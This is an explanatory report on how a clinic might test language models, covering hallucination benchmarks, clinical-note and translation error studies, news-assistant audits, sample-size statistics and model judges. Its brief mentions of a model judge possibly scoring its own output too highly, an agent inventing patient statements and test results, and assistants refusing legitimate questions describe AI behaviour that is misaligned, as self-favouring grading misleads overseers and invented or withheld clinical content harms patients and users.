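|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| o3-mini | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 13 | 6 | 33 |
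| Phi-4 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31 | 15 | 14 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 20 | 13 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the most errors on the RAGTruth summaries but came fourth at writing from data. Phi-4 tied for second on those summaries and came second to last at writing from data. Calculated from the counts, the rank correlations between the columns are:

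| | RAGTruth summaries | Questions | Writing from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| RAGTruth summaries | | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Questions | | | 0.33 |

All six correlations are positive, as we would expect from a general factor, but most are well below the 0.79 in Zhu's data. Results on the two sets of summaries correlate less with each other than each does with results on one of the other tasks. A good result on one set of summaries may therefore not predict a good result on another set or on a different task.

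Chance could explain much of this, however. The error counts for RAGTruth summaries range from 10 to 22, about the spread one would expect if all 12 models had the same true error rate. Counts that noisy cannot closely match the counts on any other task. Phi-4 made 37 errors when writing from data and Claude made 19, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. But chance might explain why Claude made 22 errors on summaries and Phi-4 made 12, so the ranking of these two models may not really reverse between the tasks.

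The number of errors counted also depends on the judge. FaithJudge found 52 faulty responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash across the four sets when o3-mini was the judge. The count was 71 when Llama 4 Maverick was the judge, and 31 when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own responses.

### Errors on supplied text and errors from memory

A model can misstate a fact that is correct in the document it was given, and this kind of error matters for the clinic's summaries. It can also get a fact wrong because it has to answer from memory and didn't learn the fact in training, which matters if staff ask it a question without giving it any material.

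Google's FACTS Leaderboard tests both. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report results for 15 models. One part gives the model a document and asks it to summarise it, rewrite it or answer questions about it. A response counts as correct only if it meets the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Another part asks short factual questions, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, which the model must answer from memory. A third lets the model search the web, and a fourth is about images. Seven of the models compare as follows:

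| Model | Supplied text: correct | Web search: correct | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Memory: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 84% | 76% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 64% | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 78% | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| o3 | 36% | 75% | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62% | 73% | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 60% | 31% | 64% | 5% |
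| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 68% |

The leaderboard's overall score, which is the average of its four parts, is almost the same for o3 (52.0) and Claude 4.5 Opus (51.3). But o3 did far better when answering from memory and far worse when working from supplied text, so a clinic that wanted summaries would probably have been wrong to choose o3 for its slightly higher average.

A newer version of a model can also do better on some tasks and worse on others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 20 points higher with web search, but five points lower when working from supplied text, a gap larger than the margin of error. Vectara's leaderboard also ranked Gemini 3 Pro below an older Gemini model.

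Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on supplied text and accuracy from memory is 0.28. The correlation is low partly because accuracy from memory counts "I don't know" as a failure. GPT-5 mini had nearly the lowest accuracy from memory but gave the fewest wrong answers of any model, because it declined two-thirds of the questions. When the models are ranked by wrong answers from memory instead, the correlation with errors on supplied text is 0.43.

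The percentages in the table can be used to rank models within a column, but not to compare one column with another. The researchers kept only memory questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong, and a long response to a document fails if a single claim lacks support. The table therefore does not show that models generally make more errors from memory than on supplied text.

The leaderboard's design may also make its parts seem less related than they are. Accuracy on supplied text and accuracy with web search have a rank correlation of only 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on supplied text, where it was one of the two judges and may have scored its own output too highly. It came last with web search, where it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed questions it could answer without searching. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Flash and the closely related Gemini 2.5 Pro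 raises the correlation to 0.54.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Large studies find strong correlations between tasks partly because the models they test differ so much. Ruan and colleagues included models of many sizes, and Ren and colleagues tested models with from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Almost any task will separate models that far apart. A buyer normally chooses among models that are all fairly good. These models differ less in overall ability, so variation in how each performs from task to task matters more.

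If r is the correlation in the whole group, and the models under consideration vary only u times as much on the first task, then the correlation among them is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the relationship between the tasks is otherwise the same. With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 and a third of the original spread, r′ is 0.39. A buyer could therefore see only a moderate correlation among the leading models even if the general factor is strong.

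One weak model can greatly affect the correlation between two tasks. In Tamber and colleagues' counts, the correlation between answering questions and writing from data falls from 0.33 to 0.13 without Llama 3.1 8B, which did worst at both. The correlation between FaithBench summaries and writing from data stays at 0.85 without that model, so not every correlation depends on one weak model.

Release dates have a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish the size of the drop. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same period.

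The small studies tested only a dozen models, so their correlations are very uncertain. The correlation of 0.15 between results on RAGTruth summaries and on writing from data is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.7. For the correlation of 0.28 between results with supplied text and from memory, the true value could be anything from about −0.3 to 0.7. Either relationship could be fairly strong, but these results don't justify relying on it.

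Wang and colleagues found that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. Across seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records a model recognised on R-Judge was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, it was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

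### Average quality and rare failures

Even if average quality on two tasks were closely related, the failures that worry the clinic most might not be. Ordinary items account for most of a benchmark score, while a wrong dose in a leaflet or a query that exposes patient records may occur once in hundreds of outputs. A model can also do well on average and still have a particular fault. In code generation, for example, many programs that work are insecure.

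Rare failures are also hard to compare between models. Suppose one model makes a critical error in 0.5% of translations and another in 1%. On 200 test passages, they would make one and two such errors on average, and there is about a 39% chance that the second model would make no more critical errors than the first. A test of this size can barely rank two models on one task, so it cannot show whether the ranking would hold on another. The studies of general factors do not answer this question either, because they analyse average scores.

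### What a general score can be used for

A general score is good for drawing up a shortlist, and the clinic could safely use one to rule out models that are far behind. In Zhu's test on work-like benchmarks, predicting a model's score on one benchmark from the average of its other scores gave a typical error of about 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for different models are independent and follow a normal curve, a model that the average puts two standard deviations ahead of another has less than a 1% chance of being worse on the new benchmark.

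If the predicted lead is only 0.2 standard deviations, the chance that the order is wrong rises to 38%. Leading models are often about this close, so using the general score to choose between them would be little better than choosing at random. The score also gives only a model's relative position, not its error rate. The clinic could learn that a model is probably among the better ones at translation, but not how many of its leaflets would contain a wrong dose.

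A good result on one of the clinic's own tasks is an even worse substitute for testing the others than a general score is, because it covers fewer kinds of work. It may still help the clinic decide which model to test first.

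## How much does the use change the result when the task is the same?

Summarising a record for a doctor and summarising it for the patient are the same task, but one test may not cover both. The use can change how often errors occur, because the material differs in subject, length, language and quality. It can also change how much harm an error does, which depends on who reads the output, whether anyone checks it and what happens next.

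Suppose 2% of the clinic's summaries leave out an allergy. If the doctor catches eight in ten of these omissions by opening the full record, four summaries in 1,000 mislead her. If software copies the summary straight into a referral letter, all 20 go out with the allergy missing. The model's error rate is the same, but five times as many errors get through. As a rough formula:

expected harm per output = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

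Benchmarks usually measure only the error rate. The clinic has to find out the rest for itself.

### Notes of medical consultations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn transcripts of mock consultations into clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly varying the prompt and the steps around it. Two doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

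| | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Share of these that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17%) |

Asgari and colleagues correctly conclude that an unsupported statement is more likely to cause harm than an omission, but omissions were so common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A clinic that checked only for unsupported statements would miss more than three-quarters of the major errors.

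About 30% of the unsupported statements reversed something from the consultation. Most of these reversals were in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. They report that their best set-ups made fewer errors than an earlier study had found in human notes. In their own comparison, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions.

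A hospital in Japan later used the same severity criteria on AI-assisted discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 unsupported statements, ten of them major, and one omission. The share of major errors was similar to that in the consultation notes, but the kinds of error differed. Twelve of the 19 (63%) mixed up unrelated topics, compared with 17% in the consultation notes, and none reversed a fact. If reversals had been as common as in the consultation notes, the chance of finding none among 19 errors would have been only about 0.1%. A checker designed to catch reversals would therefore have been nearly useless in the Japanese hospital, although it would have helped with the consultation notes.

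### Answers about the news

AI assistants also summarise when they answer questions about the news, but they first have to find the articles. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of such answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether they added opinions that were not in the source.

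Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Another 20% had accuracy problems, and 14% lacked context. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

The share of answers with a significant issue varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 9% for the question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the one about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions where facts and opinions are hard to separate.

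The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would give that instruction, and it may have made sourcing harder.

The BBC ran a similar test six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. The earlier test used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison reflects changes in the product as well as in the models. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

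Two later tests measured different things. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated facts as current or presented the rules of one UK nation as if they applied to all four. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Neither test shows whether the 45% has fallen, but in both, the faults depended on the subject or the product.

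### Why 1.47% and 45% are not comparable

The figures for consultations and news aren't directly comparable, because Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while the journalists counted whole answers. If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and the errors fall at random, a text of 15 sentences has a 20% chance of containing at least one. The share of news answers with a significant accuracy issue was also 20%. So although models appear about 30 times as reliable with consultations as with news, the underlying rates could be much closer.

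The two studies also counted different kinds of problems. Nearly a third of the news answers had a sourcing problem, a category that doesn't apply to a note based on a single transcript. A clinical error was "major" if it could change a patient's treatment, while an issue in a news answer was "significant" if a journalist considered it serious. The models were different too, and the news assistants had to search the web while GPT-4 received the full transcript.

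Even within medicine, published rates of unsupported content vary too much to show much about the effect of the use case. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small open models summarising reports of stroke procedures had rates of 23% to 25%. Three-quarters of those errors concerned which blood vessel the doctors had treated or which side it was on. A weaker model, a harder subject and a different way of counting could each explain why the rates differ.

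Researchers have to keep the model and the grader the same to isolate the effect of the material. In *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 rewrote discharge letters for patients with three conditions. Medical errors occurred in 2.5% of the sentences about high blood pressure, 3.7% of those about diabetes and 4.5% of those about diabetic kidney disease. There were only 31 errors in total, so chance could explain the difference. Vectara's leaderboard is better evidence because it is much larger, and its error rates differed by subject and generally rose with length.

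### Discharge instructions by language

For translation, the language can affect the result more than any other feature of the use. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared software and professional translations, into four languages, of 34 sets of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. Other translators graded the results in 148 short sections, without knowing which version was which. The table shows how often they found an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

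| Language | Sections: software | Sections: professionals | Whole instructions: software | Whole instructions: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one section, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", and in another, a feeding tube became a test tube. The Spanish results for whole instructions were eight sets against four, a difference that could be due to chance.

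Different people graded each language, so differences in strictness could account for some of the variation, but probably not much. The same person graded both versions of each section, and the professionals' error rates varied far less between languages than the software's. Perfection is also the wrong standard for comparison, since most of the Chinese instructions had at least one such error even when a professional had translated them.

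The software was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a specialised translation program. The hospital had also considered a large language model but feared it would invent content. The error rates therefore do not apply to current language models, but the warning about testing each language separately still applies to them.

There is less evidence on language models. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate on four short texts. Professional translators found nothing potentially harmful in ChatGPT-4's 12 translations. Copilot and Google Translate each produced two potentially harmful translations into Albanian and one into Brazilian Portuguese. With only 12 translations, ChatGPT-4's true rate of potentially harmful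 translations could be as high as about 22%, and the study had no human translations for comparison.

None of the three tools produced a potentially harmful translation into Vietnamese, but Seattle's software made serious errors in 41% of the sections it translated into that language. The tools, texts and graders all differed, so the clinic could not take either figure as the risk for its own Vietnamese patients.

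Some results disagree because one study counts errors by sentence and another by section. According to the review *Beyond translation*, a 2025 study found that GPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences into Chinese without an error that could affect care or understanding. In Russian, GPT-4's accuracy was about 89% and Google Translate's about 80%, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. The sentence figures can't be compared directly with Seattle's, where 52% of sections had a serious error, because a section can contain several sentences. If 10% of sentences were faulty at random, a section of four sentences would have a 34% chance of containing a fault.

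Even translations into a widely spoken language can need local checks. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot with Claude Sonnet, found the translations clinically acceptable, but reviewers flagged one because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions.

### Testing the application as well as the model

The clinic's staff use an *application*, which combines a model with a prompt, any documents it retrieves, output filters and sometimes a human reviewer. Each of these can change the error rate.

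Asgari and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt and the workflow with the same version of GPT-4. Each row covers 25 notes.

| Set-up | Major unsupported statements | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt with more detailed rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed fields, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

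Listing the facts first produced six times as many major unsupported statements as the first structured prompt. This set-up accounts for 54 of the 191 unsupported statements in the whole study, so the overall rate of 1.47% does not describe any particular application.

The revised prompt dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death" and added rules, such as recording all important negative findings and always stating whether the patient has drug allergies. Because several things changed at once, the results do not show which change helped. The fall from four major unsupported statements to one could also be due to chance. The researchers kept revising their prompts after seeing the errors, so the best set-ups might do less well on new consultations.

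Retrieved documents can introduce errors that no test of the model alone would find. In the news audit, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway", citing a BBC article from 2006. The Gemini assistant had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, three times the rate of the next worst assistant. Yet in the BBC's tests it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second on Google's FACTS Leaderboard for working from supplied text. That model was also one of the leaderboard's judges. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, so much of Gemini's trouble probably came from how the product found and cited sources.

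A filter can remove many errors without making the output safe. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes an agent that diagnosed simulated patients and sometimes invented their statements or test results. A second model blocked 532 of its 728 inventions. The other 196 affected the diagnosis in about 70% of the cases. A buyer told only that the filter stopped 73% of inventions would get a much better impression of it than one told how many cases were still affected.

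Adapting an application to its users can also help. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that tailoring drafted replies to each doctor's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

Sometimes it is best to stop using the model for part of a task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan that occasionally gave an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They now display temperatures and other vital signs directly from the record and use the model only for descriptive text. They could not have used a general summarisation score to decide which parts of the note the model should write.

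### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Many applications rely on a person to catch the model's errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 in a simulation described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before sending it.

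The 20 doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors did not adequately deal with the errors, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

This was a small test with invented patients, and doctors may take more care when the patient is real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use, so it may be wrong to assume that doctors routinely send drafts unedited. But the drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, and doctors may have shortened them without noticing mistakes.

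Suppose 40 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, a filter stops half of them and the reviewer corrects 30% of the rest. Patients then receive 14 faulty messages. A test of the model alone would find 40 errors, and a manager who trusted the review completely would expect none to reach patients. The real number could be higher than 14, because errors that pass the filter are likely to be harder for a person to spot too, and a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may read less carefully.

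Martos and colleagues note that US rules require human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. People who ask an assistant about the news have no such reviewer, and many would not think to check the answer themselves. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

### What carries over to a new use

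Results depend so much on the material, the application and the reviewer that the clinic mostly can't use scores from earlier tests to predict its own. Error rates for Vietnamese discharge instructions differed greatly between two hospital studies, and nobody could have predicted the Japanese hospital's mix of errors from the consultation notes.

Lists of failure modes carry over to new uses much better. The Japanese hospital could use Asgari and colleagues' categories, and because the categories were the same, the difference in results was informative. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their audit lists the errors assistants make with news, including unverifiable sources, refusals of legitimate questions and an over-confident tone. Much of it would apply to any system that answers questions from documents.

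Test designs and grading scales can also be reused from one use to another. In both hospital studies of translation, professional translators scored fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced the text. The clinic could do the same with 30 of its own leaflets. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and ranking them by seriousness. The clinic could use such a method but set its own severity ratings, since a missing allergy matters more in an automatic referral than in a summary the doctor checks against the record.

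A list of error types borrowed from another use still needs local additions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 3.4% of 1,469 responses to clinicians in African primary care contained invented or inaccurate content. The system interpreted "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinicians meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A general list might include "misread abbreviation", but only local staff would know to test "FGC". Graders also need a local check, because a model that agrees with doctors when grading English notes may not agree with them on Portuguese ones.

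Researchers have rarely measured how well scores from one use predict results in another. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only two of which tested the system on data from another institution or patient population. Until more studies do this, a published error rate can help a clinic decide which errors to look for, but not predict how often they will occur there.

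## How is a test for one task and one use built?

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a language model can translate its discharge instructions from English into Portuguese. No settled procedure exists for testing this. In early 2026 NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, reproducible tests were only beginning to emerge. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, proposes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests.

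### Describing the use and ranking the failures

The clinic starts by writing down the use: "Doctors write the instructions in English, often from a template. The model translates them. A nurse who does not read Portuguese hands over the printout, and the patient follows it at home." Nobody after the model can catch an error, so the error rate the clinic measures will be close to the rate that reaches patients.

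It may also show that part of the work doesn't need a model. In the Seattle hospital study, 27 of the 34 sets of instructions came entirely from templates. A translator could approve a Portuguese version of each template once, and the clinic could reuse it for every patient. The model would then translate only what doctors type themselves, so the test should concentrate on that text.

Next, the clinic lists the failure modes and gives each a severity, before anyone has seen an output. Martos and colleagues used a scale that it could copy:

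| Score | Effect of the error | Example from Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | The instruction to take rescue medicine is missing |
| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" becomes "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping" is unintelligible in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist |
| 4 | Unclear | "Lethargy" becomes "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | None | "On-call" is missing from a doctor's job title |

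When the translators were unsure how an error would affect care, two paediatricians scored it. The clinic also needs doctors to score such errors, because translators can't always judge how a mistranslation would affect a patient. The clinic might class scores of 1 and 2 as critical errors, and count refusals separately because the nurse would notice them.

### Choosing the leaflets

The test should use real discharge instructions. Martos and colleagues took theirs from a year of hospital records, because instructions written for a study tend to be tidier than the ones doctors issue. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* mentions that typing and dictation errors, missing information and overcomplicated terms could spoil a translation.

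The Seattle researchers skipped repeated diagnoses to cover a wider range of subjects. That finds more kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure the error rate patients face, because common diagnoses are underrepresented. The clinic could draw two samples and report them separately. A random sample of last year's leaflets would estimate the error rate. A second sample, chosen for wording known to cause errors, such as "every other day", "do not" and local abbreviations, would show what goes wrong.

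Even a random sample leaves some doubt about other leaflets. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The clinic cares about accuracy on the wider population, since it will be translating next year's leaflets. That accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, and two models can differ significantly on the test items without differing significantly on the wider population.

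### How many leaflets are enough?

The clinic should set its limit before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to accept any result. Martos and colleagues decided in advance that the software's average score could be at most 0.2 points below the professionals' on a five-point scale, and calculated that they needed 148 sections of text to check this. A limit on the average suits overall quality but is poor at catching rare, harmful errors. The Spanish software translations averaged 4.66 for severity and the professionals' averaged 4.69, yet 7% of both the software's and the professionals' sections contained an error that could affect care.

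Suppose the clinic instead decides that at most 1% of leaflets may contain a critical error. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random leaflets all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 leaflets contain no critical errors, the upper 95% bound on the true rate of such errors is about 1%. Drug safety specialists use the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If the 300 leaflets were split equally between three languages, finding no critical errors would only show that the rate in each language was below about 3%.

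Demanding a perfect result has a drawback, which is that many good models will fail. The clinic can allow one or two errors if it tests more leaflets:

| Critical errors allowed | Leaflets needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 41% |
| 1 | 475 | 58% |
| 2 | 630 | 71% |

When a test does find errors, the clinic needs an interval around the rate. Suppose 6 of 300 leaflets contain a critical error. The formula in most textbooks is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.4% to 3.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula makes the uncertainty look too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors at all, the interval has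 no width, as if the clinic knew the true rate to be exactly zero. One of the alternatives they recommend is the *Wilson interval*:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 6 errors in 300 leaflets, this gives 0.9% to 4.3%.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Seattle's 148 sections came from only 34 documents, and a document on a difficult subject may well contain several errors. If the correlation between sections of the same document were 0.3, the 148 sections would give about as much information as 74 independent ones. Counting whole leaflets instead of sections avoids most of this problem.

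Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose both translate the same 300 leaflets, and the first makes critical errors in 18 of them and the second in 10. If six leaflets have critical errors in both translations, the comparison depends on the 16 where only one model made a critical error, 12 for the first model and 4 for the second. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

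### Can a model judge do the grading?

Several hundred leaflets is a lot for professional translators to read. The clinic could use a model as the judge instead, but how far it could trust the model's judgments depends heavily on the task.

The broadest comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from almost perfect to none:

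| What GPT-4o judged | Agreement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows an instruction | 0.84 | Cohen's kappa |
| Whether a summary's facts match its source | 0.72 | Cohen's kappa |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | Cohen's kappa |
| Quality of summaries, two datasets | 0.59 and 0.35 | Rank correlation |
| Quality of translations from 2020, two language pairs | 0.63 and 0.54 | Rank correlation |
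| Quality of translations from 2023, same pairs | 0.22 and 0.17 | Rank correlation |

On both measures, 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but the two are not interchangeable. For summary facts, GPT-4o agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single person did (0.74). The safety results may look worse than they should, because models often explained medical items instead of giving verdicts, and the researchers replaced missing verdicts with random ones.

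Newer work uses better judges and still finds large differences between tasks. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which judges came close to human graders on code translated between programming languages, but did worse on summaries of code. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a study in which judges were better at ranking summarisation systems than at ranking translation systems.

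The results also vary within a single task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts on 320 summaries. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but negative, or worse than chance, for fluency. This may be partly because the judges were told to look for formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. The choice of judge matters too. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences from summaries as faithful or not. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

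How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average rating of three experts, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with that of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they had not answered at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

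Bavaresco and colleagues had found the opposite on their graded datasets, where models agreed more with non-experts. I wouldn't try to settle which pattern is typical, and the clinic doesn't need to.

The clinic needs to check the judge against the people whose verdict it would act on, in this case professional translators and, for severity, clinicians. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines judges on three software tasks after sorting the items by how much the human raters agreed. The clinic could sort its own items this way, because a judge that matches the translators only on obvious cases would be little help with the rest.

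### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two figures describe how well a judge detects faulty translations. Its *sensitivity* is the share of faulty translations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good ones that it passes. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 1,000 leaflets. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

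true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

About 93 leaflets are faulty and 907 are good. The judge flags 120 leaflets, of which about 75 are faulty and 45 are good.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected rate less certain. If they came from 100 faulty and 100 good translations that people had labelled, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because a small change in the false-alarm rate affects more than 900 good leaflets. Labelling 400 good translations instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 13%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

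Finding 100 faulty translations takes the most work. At a fault rate of 9.3%, a translator would have to read more than 1,000 leaflets to find them. Planting errors in good translations is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

A correction can also make a comparison between two models worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge that guesses has a J of 0. As a judge, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers, 0.18 on the same model's biology answers and 0.53 on another model's biology answers. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores as if the judge were equally good on each, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model.

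The clinic could run into this if one translation model writes more fluently and its errors are harder to spot. In this invented example, the judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both models but misses more of model B's errors:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faulty leaflets | 8% | 10% |
| Share of those that the judge flags | 90% | 50% |
| Observed rate | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| "Corrected" with a shared sensitivity of 0.80 | 9.1% | 6.0% |

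Model B is worse but looks better, and the correction increases its apparent lead. The clinic therefore has to check the judge separately on each model's translations and on each language.

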